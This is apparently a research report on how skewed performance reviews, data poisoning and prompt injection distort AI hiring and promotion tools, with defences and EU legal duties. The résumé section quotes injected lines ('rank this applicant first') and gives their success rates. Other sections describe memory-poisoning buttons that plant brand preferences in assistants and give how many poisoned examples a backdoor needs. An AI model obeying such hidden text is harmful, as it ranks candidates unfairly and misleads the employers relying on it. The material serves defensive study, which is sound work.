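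Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Yet people who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally and those with the generic AI favoured men. Participants' own preferences still influenced their choices whichever AI they had, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

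An AI's bias can affect outcomes even when people rely on it only a little. A small push in the same direction on every decision can reverse a group's overall results, even if most of the decisions would have been the same without it.

People sometimes push back against a biased score. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports an online experiment with 260 participants, half of whom saw scores that were 10% lower for Turkish applicants than for equally qualified Germans. Participants could adjust every score, and those who saw the biased scores made larger changes. They were also dissatisfied with the final shortlist in 60% of cases, compared with 50% among those who saw unbiased scores.

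Participants corrected for only part of the bias. The study's figures imply that, compared with the unbiased group, they narrowed the gap between matched German and Turkish applicants by about 4 points on average, out of a penalty of up to 10. Only 41% reported noticing a bias in favour of Germans, and 12% of people whose scores had no bias also reported one. Most participants had no experience in human resources, so recruiters might do better, or they might trust a familiar tool more.

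Resistance to AI advice can also hurt the group that needs help. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* describes a German hiring experiment in which participants were less likely to choose foreign-race candidates whom the AI recommended. The researchers suspected a general dislike of algorithmic advice. Explanations don't reliably help people tell good advice from bad, either. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, another study of personnel selection, found that explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong recommendations.

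### What a reviewer can still put right

The length of the shortlist matters as much as the reviewer's judgement. Suppose the fictional firm has 84 posts to fill, and its usual cut-off gives a shortlist of 100 people from group A and 69 from group B. If we ignore random errors in the scores, the outcome depends on what the reviewer knows and how many files they receive.

| Who makes the final choice | Group A promoted | Group B promoted | Selection ratio |
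|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, by its own scores | 51 | 33 | 0.65 |
| A reviewer who trusts the same skewed ratings | 51 | 33 | 0.65 |
| A reviewer who knows everyone's true performance, with a shortlist of 169 | 42 | 42 | 1.00 |
| The same reviewer, with a shortlist of only 84 | 51 | 33 | 0.65 |

The third row comes out even because the skew removed only borderline members of group B from the shortlist. That shortlist has twice as many names as there are posts, so it still includes all the strongest people, and a well-informed reviewer can find them. The same reviewer has no choice to make when the shortlist has 84 names.

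This case is idealised, since no manager knows true performance. But it suggests that a firm should give reviewers more candidates than it needs and some evidence, such as work samples, besides the assistant's score and the reviews behind it.

### When the system acts on its own ranking

Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from Resume Builder, a careers website, that 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. An AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks as well as write about them, could also send invitations, book interviews and close applications.

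The data from Jobindex give a rough idea of how much difference human involvement makes there. Kaya and Bogers calculated what would have happened if the portal had automatically contacted the recommender's top candidates for each job, in the same number that recruiters actually contacted. The table compares women's chances of being in each group with men's.

| Who picks the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
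|---|---|
| The recommender alone (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters searching after reading the recommendations | 0.88 |

Even recruiters who only picked from the recommender's list made the selection noticeably fairer. Recruiters may choose more fairly when they put more effort into a file. When they searched alone, the ratio was 0.69 among the candidates whose entries they viewed and 0.81 among those they contacted. The ratio compares all available men and women, who may want different jobs, so 1.00 is not necessarily the right target for every post.

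When no person reviews a recommendation, a mistake may also go unnoticed until after it takes effect. A manager who disagrees with a recommendation can ignore it. If an agent has already rejected an outside applicant, the firm has to discover the error and reopen the case, and the applicant may no longer be available.

A person should review an agent's rejections, even if its invitations go out automatically. Wrongly adding someone to an interview list wastes an hour of the firm's time, but when the agent wrongly removes someone, there is no interview in which anybody could notice the mistake.

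### When many employers share a model

A skew in the fictional firm's own reviews affects people at that firm, while a fault in a shared model affects applicants at every employer that uses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes an applicant who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. It quotes the concern that such applicants could be "locked out of the market".

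*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real screening results for people who applied to several employers that used models from pymetrics. It found 42 models that each screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company would also be rejected by any other that used the same model.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment with human employers, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, and the share of applicants rejected by every firm was close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The pymetrics study also simulated assessing each applicant with every model. Every applicant would have received at least one recommendation, although many had received none for the jobs they actually applied for.

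To see how sharing affects a skew, suppose a candidate applies to ten employers, each of which selects 10% of group A, and a skew of 0.2 lowers the selection rate for group B to 6.9%.

| How the ten employers decide | Group A: at least one offer | Group B: at least one offer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same score | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| Independently, all skewed against group B | 65% | 51% | 0.78 |
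| Independently, half skewed against group B and half in its favour | 65% | 67% | 1.03 |

Discrimination by human employers varies a great deal from firm to firm, so a person one employer treats unfairly may do better at the next. Independent decisions give everyone more chances, and skews in opposite directions roughly cancel out. This is why Bone and colleagues treat shared bias as a new pattern of exclusion.

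The table exaggerates the harm of a shared score in one respect. If ten employers all want the same few people, most of those people will turn down most of the offers, and the employers must move down the list. A shared model also does not reduce the number of jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore makes the objection conditional, arguing that people whom every employer excludes can reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce this exclusion rather than shift it to someone else.

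Buying models from different suppliers may not provide that alternative. The models Bone and colleagues tested came from several developers and still tended to reject the same people after post-training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the degree of overlap between firms' models in its hiring simulations, from every firm using one model, through firms using different models from one company, to firms picking models at random.

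Poisoning can also affect more employers when they share a model. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a supplier's model could influence the decisions of every client, whereas one who alters a single employer's reviews can influence that employer's decisions.

### Instructions hidden in a résumé

An applicant can also influence a screening model with a line hidden in the résumé, as in OWASP's example. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, using pools of ten synthetic résumés for one IT support job. One kind of line praised the applicant ("This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate"), and the other told the model to rank the applicant first whatever the résumé contained.

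In some pools all ten candidates had five years of experience, and in others half had ten years. The table shows how many places one altered résumé gained on average.

| Altered résumé | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, equal candidates | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Instruction, equal candidates | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Praise, less experienced candidate in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction, less experienced candidate in a mixed pool | 6.5 | 2.6 |

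A gain of 6.5 places would move a candidate from eighth to first or second. The advantage shrinks as more résumés contain the line. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it had almost disappeared once about 80% of the résumés did. Baxi and colleagues did not include a human reviewer, who might notice that the winning candidate had half the experience of the others.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested other forms of hidden text. They used 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements, and had models rate each applicant as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They tried direct instructions, invisible keywords copied from the job description, invented experience and attempts to manipulate the job requirements, each in four places in the profile. Some types of attack raised the rating more than 80% of the time.

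The defences tested worked only modestly. A warning in the model's prompt reduced attacks by 10.1% but increased false rejections by 12.5%, and an adapter trained to recognise foreign instructions reduced attacks by 15.4% but increased false rejections by 10.4%. Using both reduced attacks by 26.3%. False rejections harm honest applicants, so a defence like this could do more harm than a few cheats would have done.

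If the system reads a résumé once and discards it, an instruction hidden in the résumé distorts only one ranking. This helps one applicant at the expense of those they overtake, but it isn't data poisoning. The effect lasts longer if the employer keeps the text or the result.

| What the employer keeps | What the hidden line can affect | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One ranking | Until that ranking is out of use |
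| The résumé, in a retrieval store | Any later search that fetches it | Until someone removes it from the store |
| A note in the assistant's memory | Later advice on related questions | Until someone deletes the note and anything derived from it |
| The "strong match" verdict, as a training label | Later applicants with similar résumés | Until the firm retrains or replaces the model |

In the last row, the verdict produced by the hidden text can look like an honest past decision even after the firm deletes that text.

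### Planted memories

People already try to plant lasting recommendations in the memories of ordinary AI assistants. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already typed in. Besides the summary request the visitor expects, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company behind the page as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that as a memory, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

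Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real companies promoting themselves, in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One was a security vendor. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs hardly any technical skill to use them.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants changed their advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and the researchers could no longer reproduce some earlier results in Microsoft's Copilot. None of the reported examples involved hiring.

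But the method would carry over easily to hiring. A recruiter might click such a button on a training provider's website, and months later the assistant might favour applicants who hold that provider's certificate. The assistant would cite a real qualification each time, so the recruiter would have no obvious reason to question its recommendations. If only some groups could afford the course, the certificate would also act as a proxy for group membership, and the provider's advertising would lead to discrimination that nobody intended.

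## Detecting and repairing poisoned or skewed data

An employer that suspects its assistant is biased can examine the source of the records, the records themselves, the model's internals, its individual answers, or the overall pattern of its decisions. Each check misses some problems, and those that detect poisoning well often fail to detect skew.

| What the firm examines | Typical check | Against poisoned data | Against skewed records |
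|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of records | Compare each file with a code saved earlier | Finds later tampering | Finds nothing wrong |
| The records | Look for unusual ones | Finds crude fakes | May flag the fair reviews |
| The model's internals | Look for unusual activity | Sometimes finds a backdoor | Little use |
| Its answers | Paired tests | Misses a trigger nobody tests | Finds bias tied to the tested detail |
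| Its decisions in total | Compare selection rates | Misses attacks that affect few people | Finds the gap but not the cause |

### Checking where records came from

A firm can use a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a file, to detect tampering. Changing even one character in the file changes the code. The fictional firm would compute a hash when a manager submits a review and store it where people who edit reviews can't access it. Before each round of training and each rebuild of the retrieval store, it would recompute the hashes and compare them with the stored ones. OWASP recommends the same check for a model's weights, to detect changes to the approved version.

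A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the firm saved it. The hash will match even if a manager lied in the original review or wrote an honest but skewed one.

Records of who wrote each review and what happened to it afterwards are more informative. A firm that finds one false review can pull up everything else from the same account. It can also compare managers, which may give a first hint of skew. But OWASP points out that an inventory like this blocks nothing until someone builds a check that uses it. For example, the firm could block training if any review lacked an author or failed its hash check.

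### Looking for unusual records

Outlier filters flag records that differ from the rest. They catch crude poisoning, but if most records are wrong in the same way, the correct records are the outliers.

Suppose the firm's filter predicts each rating from the rest of the employee's record. Honest ratings vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the firm sets the filter to flag any rating more than 1 unit, or two standard deviations, from the prediction. The filter learned from past reviews, nearly all of which rated group B 0.2 units too low, so its predictions for group B are also 0.2 units too low.

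| Type of review in group B | Average distance from the prediction | Chance that the filter flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skewed review | 0 | 4.6% |
| Fair review | +0.2 | 6.3% |
| Fake review with a very low rating | −2 | 98% |

The filter catches nearly all the fakes. But it flags fair reviews more often than skewed ones, mostly because the fair ones seem too generous. If the firm deleted everything the filter flagged, group B's remaining reviews would be very slightly more skewed than before.

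More sophisticated filters can have the same problem. OWASP lists Reject on Negative Impact, which measures how a single record affects the model's performance. If the firm measures performance on held-out reviews, which have the same skew, a fair review will tend to make the result worse. Another method, TRIM, trains the model repeatedly and leaves out the records with the largest errors, which could also include the fair reviews.

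OWASP acknowledges that outlier filters can remove rare but valid examples and that careful attackers can make poisoned examples look normal. It suggests using two thresholds, so that software removes extreme outliers and a person investigates milder ones. With personnel records, a person should probably review every flagged record, because the filter will often flag people with unusual careers.

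To find skew, the firm needs evidence from outside the reviews. It could ask independent assessors to judge a sample of employees' work without seeing names, groups or earlier ratings. If group B's old ratings fall further below the new ones than group A's do, the old ratings are probably skewed.

The size of the sample matters. Suppose the assessors are fair, and that old and new ratings both contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between an employee's two ratings then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. With n employees from each group, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

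0.71 × √(2/n) ≈ 1/√n

A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap that is 2.8 times its standard error. To detect a skew of 0.2, the firm therefore needs n = (2.8/0.2)² = 196 employees from each group. Assessing that many people is a lot of work, but feasible for a company with 2,000 staff.

### Looking inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces an answer. *Activation clustering* groups the training examples by these numbers. If 500 reviews have the verdict "ready for promotion" and 60 of them form a separate, tight group, the model may be reaching that verdict in a different way for those 60, perhaps through a trigger phrase. Someone can then read those reviews to look for the cause. A related method, *spectral signatures*, searches for a pattern of activations that makes a small set of records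 stand out.

A firm that rents a closed model usually can't see the model's activations, so it would have to rely on the supplier to run this check. The check can also miss poisoning. Al Mamun and colleagues taught models to refuse requests about a chosen group, and the detectors they tried largely missed the attack.

Neither method is likely to reveal skew. Group B is half the workforce, and managers underrated nearly everyone in it, so no small set of records stands out.

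### Testing the model's answers

Paired tests can reveal bias that the model has learned, whether it learned it from an attacker or from honest managers. The number of pairs needed depends on how often the model treats the two versions of an application differently. If D is the share of pairs with different decisions and d is the gap to detect, then

number of pairs ≈ 2.8² × D / d²

Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo gives a realistic value for D. The model made different decisions in 1,396 (953 + 443) of 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. The table shows how many pairs are needed to detect a 2-percentage-point gap, with the same significance level and chance of detection as before.

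| Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 2%, all favouring the same group | about 390 |
| 6% | about 1,180 |
| 10% | about 1,960 |
| 20% | about 3,920 |

If the model decides 6% of pairs differently, a test of 300 pairs could reliably detect a gap of about 4 percentage points, but not 2. Pairing still requires far fewer applications than comparing unrelated ones. If the model accepted about half of all applicants, the firm would need roughly 9,800 unrelated applications from each group to detect a 2-point gap.

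These figures apply when every pair comes from a different application, the model gives the same answer each time, and the firm compares only two groups. Putting ten pairs of names on one résumé doesn't create ten independent tests, and Yadav had to correct the analysis of embedding models for much the same reason. A firm that tests several groups or job types needs more pairs, because some differences will appear by chance.

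Even a large paired test can miss skew that enters through the records. If both versions of an application contain the same unfairly low rating, comparing the results won't reveal that the rating is unfair. A model with no bias of its own would pass the test and still repeat the skew in the ratings.

Paired tests are also poor at finding backdoors. Suppose one CV in 1,000 contains a trigger phrase that makes the model recommend the applicant. In a test with 1,180 pairs, the phrase would appear in about one pair. Both versions of that CV would contain it, so the model would recommend both and the pair would show no difference.

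The firm can adapt the test by changing a phrase instead of a name. It could look for phrases that appear in only a few training records with surprising verdicts, add each phrase to ordinary weak applications, and see whether the recommendation changes. This works only if the trigger is among the phrases the firm tries. HackerDNA therefore calls behavioural testing alone a weak assurance against poisoning.

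Another method, STRIP, doesn't require a list of suspected phrases. It makes random changes to an input and measures how much the model's prediction varies, because a trigger tends to force the same answer whatever else changes. The measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no decision with probability p of "yes" is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If the model recommends the candidate for half of the randomly edited versions of an ordinary CV, the entropy is 0.69. If it still recommends the candidate for 99% of the edited versions of a CV with a trigger, the entropy is 0.06. The model might also recommend an outstanding candidate almost every time, so low entropy is a reason to look at the CV but doesn't prove cheating.

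OWASP also suggests splitting the training data at random, training a separate model on each part, and ignoring any model whose outputs differ from the others'. Suppose an attacker plants 100 examples and the firm trains five models. Each model trains on about 20 of them, fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. If the attacker plants 500, each model trains on about 100, and all five may learn the backdoor. OWASP warns that the method becomes less effective as the amount of poison grows. The method has no effect on skew, because all five models learn the same deduction from group B and their outputs match.

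### Comparing decisions in total

Selection rates reflect every source of bias, including the reviews, the general-purpose model, the retrieval system and any successful attack on a large group. The firm should calculate them at each stage, from the documents the assistant fetches to the final promotions. If group B's ratio is 0.95 among the fetched reviews and 0.70 on the shortlist, most of the loss occurs after retrieval.

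Random variation can hide a real gap even in a large company. With 1,000 people in each group and true selection rates of 10% and 6.9%, a significance test on one year's figures would detect the gap only about 70% of the time. In a department of 50 people, it would almost never detect the gap. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair.

Narrow attacks are also hard to detect from totals. A backdoor that gets three members of group A promoted would raise that group's selection rate from 10.0% to 10.3%, which nobody would notice.

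### Defending the retrieval store

Tran and colleagues group retrieval defences by whether they act during document search, during re-ranking, while the model generates its answer, or afterwards, when someone traces the source of a bad answer. Two defences from 2026 show what can be done before and after the model generates an answer.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, published in October, start from the observation that several planted documents supporting the same false claim usually resemble each other. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted documents were closer to each other than to the genuine ones. Their defence has four steps:

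1. Fetch ten documents instead of five, and keep only one copy of any near-duplicates.
2. Measure each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and find the largest jump between them. The middle of that jump becomes the limit for grouping similar documents, unless it is above about 0.70, in which case nothing is grouped.
3. Give each group of three or more documents a suspicion score, and remove the group with the highest score.
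4. Let the model answer from whatever is left.

The score is

suspicion = similarity to the question × ln(number of documents + 1) / average distance from the group's centre

For example, a tight group of five planted documents might have a similarity of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.2, for a score of about 7.2. A looser group of three genuine documents, with a similarity of 0.7 and an average distance of 0.4, scores about 2.4, so the method removes the first group.

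With GuardRAG in place, the average attack success rate ranged from 0.8% to 16.2% across three question-answering datasets, six language models and three types of attack. The table shows results for one dataset with the open model Llama-2-13B.

| Attack | Success without GuardRAG | Success with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Three planted documents | 76% | 3% |
| Five planted documents in two dissimilar groups | 76% | 6% |
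| Five documents chosen with feedback from GuardRAG | 77% | 23% |

The last row is the most relevant to an insider who knows the firm's defences. GuardRAG helped a good deal there, but the attacker still succeeded almost a quarter of the time.

GuardRAG could also do harm in a personnel database. When several genuine documents made the same point in different words, it wrongly removed 35.6% of the genuine documents, and answer accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% for ordinary clean documents. Several managers who independently praise the same engineer would produce this kind of group. GuardRAG has no minimum score for removing a group, so it removes a group of honest reviews if no other group is more suspicious.

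GuardRAG would leave a lone fake review in place, because it considers only groups of three or more reviews. It also wouldn't correct skewed reviews. If every review of group B is 0.2 too low, the rest are still 0.2 too low after some are removed.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, May 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a tool meant to find the exact words behind a bad answer. It saves the question, the retrieved passages and the complete prompt each time the system answers. When someone flags an answer, RAGCharacter first looks for that answer in the passages, hides the matching words, and runs the model again. If the bad answer persists, it hides up to five whole passages, one at a time, to see which one affects the answer most. It then does the same with sentences and phrases in that passage, and keeps halving the best candidate to find the shortest text that accounts for the answer.

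Cui and Liu measured RAGCharacter's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of marked characters that were planted with the share of planted characters that the tool marked. If an attacker planted 40 characters and the tool marked those plus 10 others, the two shares would be 80% and 100%, and F1 would be 0.89. RAGCharacter's average F1 across six language models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one, depending on the attack.

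Existing tools that mark whole passages scored at most 0.34, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because a marked passage inevitably includes clean text. Versions that Cui and Liu adapted to mark shorter stretches scored between 0.25 and 0.82.

RAGCharacter would probably work less well on promotion advice than in its tests, which included only cases where the model's answer matched a planted false claim, such as the wrong capital of a country. A recommendation against promoting someone may not match any sentence in the reviews. The tool also can help only after someone notices the bad answer, and it searches only the passages the system saved for that answer.

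The tool cannot trace a general skew to particular words. If the assistant reads ten reviews of an engineer and each rating is 0.2 too low, hiding any one review leaves an average that is still 0.2 too low. The tool might find nothing, or it might flag a harmless sentence that happened to change the decision.

### Correcting labels or choosing better ones

Once the firm has measured the skew, the simplest repair is to add it back. If ŝ is the estimated skew and g is 1 for members of group B, the corrected rating is r + ŝg. This removes the average gap if the estimate is right.

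The firm's estimate of the skew may be wrong. With 196 re-assessed employees from each group, the 95% margin of error is 0.14, so the firm could easily estimate a true skew of 0.2 as anything from 0.06 to 0.34. A model trained on the corrected ratings would then recommend between 78 and 127 members of group B, when the correct number is 100. Re-assessing all 2,000 employees would narrow the range to between 90 and 111, but the firm could then train on the new ratings instead.

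A correction for the whole group also treats individuals unequally. If half of group B's managers are fair and the other half deduct 0.4, adding 0.2 to everyone in group B gives some people an undeserved bonus and leaves others with half the original penalty. The firm can't easily correct each manager separately, because with five employees from each group, the standard error of one manager's estimated skew is about 0.45, more than the skew itself.

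Reweighting leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. In the earlier example, managers gave the verdict "ready for promotion" to 30% of group A and 20% of group B. To make the rates equal, the firm could use these weights:

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ready | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Group A, not ready | 700 | 1.07 | 750 |
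| Group B, ready | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Group B, not ready | 800 | 0.94 | 750 |

Both groups now have a rate of 25%, so group membership no longer predicts the verdict. But the 100 people whom managers overlooked still have the label "not ready", and the model never learns what a good but overlooked candidate looks like. Reweighting also assumes that the rates should be equal, which is true at the fictional firm but may not be elsewhere. Nor does reweighting defend against poisoning. If an attacker had planted false "ready" records in group B, reweighting would make those records count for more.

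A better solution is to train the model to predict work-sample scores, results against centrally set targets, or the independent assessors' judgements instead of managers' ratings. These measures may be less precise than a manager's rating, but random error does much less damage than skew when there are many records. Suppose the random error in a work-sample score has a standard deviation of 1, twice that of a rating. With 1,000 people in each group, this error would typically move the measured gap between the groups by only about 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the skew.

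The new measure has to be fair, though. Sales figures will reproduce the old problem if managers give the best territories to group A.

### Removing poison from the system

The retrieval store is the easiest part to repair. The firm deletes the false documents, then rebuilds the index and any summaries or saved notes that drew on those documents from a trusted copy. It can then ask the assistant the same questions as before and check that the answers have changed. The firm loses only the genuine information, if any, in the deleted files.

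The same approach can reduce skew if the firm indexes facts such as completed projects and results, and leaves out ratings and general verdicts such as "not ready to lead". The assistant's recommendations could still reflect unfair assignments, but they would no longer be based on managers' verdicts.

If the fine-tuning is in a separate adapter, the firm can discard the adapter and return to the base model. If the firm has merged the adapter into the main weights, it needs an untouched copy of the base model. Returning to the base model removes the poison and skew that fine-tuning introduced, along with the useful skills it added, but the base model's own biases remain.

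After discarding the adapter, the firm can train a new one on repaired data. According to HackerDNA's summary of OWASP's 2026 list, the remedies for a poisoned model are to revalidate the data, retrain the model or replace it. Retraining is reliable only if the firm finds enough of the poison. If an attacker planted 200 examples of a backdoor and the firm finds only 100, the remaining 100 may still be enough to create the backdoor, since 50 to 90 were enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the attacker had instead changed 200 ratings to lower a group's average, correcting half of them would remove about half the effect. When the records themselves are skewed, retraining on the same ratings does not reduce the bias.

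### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records, without retraining it from scratch. It has performed poorly against poisoning, so it may not help a firm that has discovered a batch of false reviews.

*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", describes a 2025 evaluation by Pawelczyk and colleagues. They applied unlearning methods to sets of records made up entirely of poisoned examples, then checked whether the planted behaviour was gone. The methods often failed to remove it, across several types of attack and model. A model may stop reproducing a record but still show the behaviour it learned from that record.

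Earlier results were similar. *Potion* (2024) reports that when Goel and colleagues tested existing methods on a backdoor, two leading ones failed. A third, SSD, had limited success but severely damaged the model. Researchers designed these methods to remove private data, and *Potion* attributes the failures to differences between that task and removing poison. A firm may also know about only some of the poisoned records, so the method has to remove the effect of the rest as well.

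OWASP describes an alternative to full retraining called *selective amnesia*. The firm first fine-tunes the model on clean examples with random labels, which makes the model forget both its normal task and the backdoor. The firm then fine-tunes it on correctly labelled examples to restore the normal task. OWASP says the method needs as little as 0.1% of the original training data and no knowledge of the trigger, and that it was about 30 times faster than full retraining in a test on a standard set of handwritten digits.

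Those figures may not carry over to personnel records. If the fictional firm trained on one review per employee, 0.1% of the data would be two reviews. Restoring the normal task also requires correct labels, but a firm with skewed records would be using skewed ratings as labels.

Unlearning is the wrong way to repair skew because it would remove the influence of nearly all of group B's reviews. The model would then have very little basis for evaluating half the workforce.

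### What repairs cost in accuracy

Employers may resist these repairs because they expect a fairer model to be less accurate. Some repairs do reduce accuracy. A filter that deletes valid records leaves the model less data to learn from, and GuardRAG's accuracy, measured against correct answers, fell from 90% to 72%.

A fair model looks worse than a skewed one when the test data is skewed. Suppose the firm's old model follows the ratings perfectly and recommends 100 members of group A and 69 of group B. A repaired model follows true performance perfectly and recommends 100 from each group. The two models disagree about 31 of the 2,000 employees, and a test against the ratings counts all 31 as errors by the repaired model.

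| Model | Accuracy against managers' ratings | Accuracy against true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 100% | 98.45% |
| Repaired | 98.45% | 100% |

A developer who had only the managers' ratings would report that making the model fairer had lowered its accuracy by 1.55 percentage points, when the repair had actually raised it by 1.55 points. A firm should therefore measure a repair's effect on accuracy against independent assessments or work samples, using employees whose assessments played no part in the repair.

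### OWASP's controls against both faults

OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning recommends ten controls. Most are sensible protection against an attacker, but few of them help with skewed records.

| OWASP's recommendation | Against poisoning | Against skew |
|---|---|---|
| Track the origins of data | Helps trace false records | Allows comparisons between managers |
| Vet suppliers and check outputs against trusted sources | Useful | Useful only if the trusted source is independent of the reviews |
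| Restrict unverified data and filter out anomalies | Catches crude attacks | May remove fair reviews |
| Fine-tune on data specific to the task | Little direct protection | Can make things worse if the firm's own data is skewed |
| Stop the model reaching unintended data | Useful | No effect on skew in the intended data |
| Keep versions of datasets | Lets the firm restore a clean copy | The old versions are skewed too |
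| Keep user-supplied information in a vector database | Makes removal easier | Makes correction easier |
| Test with simulated attacks | May reveal a trigger | Helps if it includes paired tests |
| Monitor training error and the model's behaviour | Can reveal some attacks | Training looks normal, but selection rates can reveal a gap |
| Use retrieval to ground answers | Fails if someone has poisoned the store | Repeats skewed reviews as evidence |

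The entry on poisoning recommends federated learning as a technique for testing robustness. This is odd even as a security measure, because OWASP's guide to development-time threats warns that federated learning gives attackers more ways to poison a model.

The gaps in the last column reflect the intended scope of OWASP's guide, which excludes false data that gets into a training set by accident because it "falls outside of the security scope". Completing a security checklist therefore doesn't show that an employer's assistant is fair.

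### A procedure for the fictional firm

The order of the work matters, because some repairs destroy evidence that the firm needs for diagnosis.

1. *Preserve the evidence.* Save copies of the model, adapter, reviews, index and logs before anyone changes them. Suspend automatic rejections in the meantime.
2. *Check for tampering.* Compare hashes and editing logs with a trusted copy, and read any records that outlier filters flag. This is cheap and can quickly reveal a crude attack.
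3. *Measure selection rates.* Calculate them for both groups at every stage, to see where group B loses ground.
4. *Test the model.* Run about 1,180 paired tests for each sign of group membership, and more if over 6% of the pairs get different decisions. Test suspicious phrases separately.
5. *Measure the skew.* Have independent assessors judge the work of about 200 employees from each group. The firm should do this even if it has already found tampering, because it may have both problems.
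6. *Repair any poisoning.* Close the attacker's access first, or the false records may return. Then remove the records and everything derived from them, rebuild the index, discard the adapter, and train a new one.
7. *Repair any skew.* Train on independent assessments or work samples where possible, and correct the old ratings only where nothing better exists. Take managers' verdicts out of the index, and change how managers write reviews so that next year's data isn't skewed in the same way.
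8. *Test again.* Use new pairs of applications and a new sample of independently assessed employees. Repeat the tests whenever the firm changes the model, the data or the questions managers ask.
9. *Reopen past decisions.* A repaired assistant does nothing for people it has already passed over. The firm should start with the members of group B whose ratings fell less than 0.2 below the cut-off, because they include the 31 who should have been recommended.

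## What the law requires of employers and suppliers

If the fictional firm finds that its assistant has underrated group B, the firm may have legal duties to the people it passed over. The law mostly treats poisoned data as a security failure, so the main issue is whether the firm protected its records. With skewed records, the issues are data quality and discrimination, and employees often don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

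Under EU data protection law, if an intruder alters ratings in personnel files, that is a personal data breach, which the firm normally has to report to the regulator within 72 hours. The same unfair ratings would not be a breach if managers had given them in good faith. Discrimination law still applies to the firm after an attack, so members of a protected group can challenge the result if fake reviews reduce their promotions.

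### Why hiring and promotion systems are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to recruit, promote and evaluate workers. According to *Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these systems are classed as high-risk because they can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights at work.

Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't usually exempt a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who can overrule it, which is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the Commission's examples also include tools that support promotion decisions, so the fictional firm's assistant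 would almost certainly count as high-risk.

The Commission exempts some narrow tasks, such as scheduling interviews or organising CVs in a searchable database, so a simple index of CVs would be exempt. A retriever that chooses which five reviews a model reads probably wouldn't be, because it is closer to a ranking tool.

Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The fictional firm fine-tuned its own assistant, so it is probably the provider. An employer that uses a bought system is a *deployer*. Its duties are lighter, but they include making sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

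### Biased data, feedback loops and poisoning in the AI Act

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them (European Commission, *Article 10*, text as amended in July 2026). They must also consider where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is supposed to measure.

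The most important issue for the fictional firm is what its data measures. The data is representative because it includes reviews of everyone, but the ratings don't measure performance equally well in both groups. The firm would not automatically break the law by missing this difference, because the data only has to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers training, validation and testing data, and a retrieval store may not count as any of these. If a firm only looks up performance reviews and never trains a model on them, the deployer's duty on input data would fit better.

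The European Commission's *Article 15* covers feedback loops under robustness and data poisoning under cybersecurity. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data.

Both paragraphs leave some doubt about whether they cover the fictional firm. Its feedback loop runs partly through people's decisions, and if the model's weights never change, the system may not count as one that continues to learn. Article 15 also describes attacks as coming from "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't fit a manager who has permission to write reviews and falsifies them. However, its specific mention of data poisoning isn't limited to third parties, so a firm would be unwise to ignore insiders.

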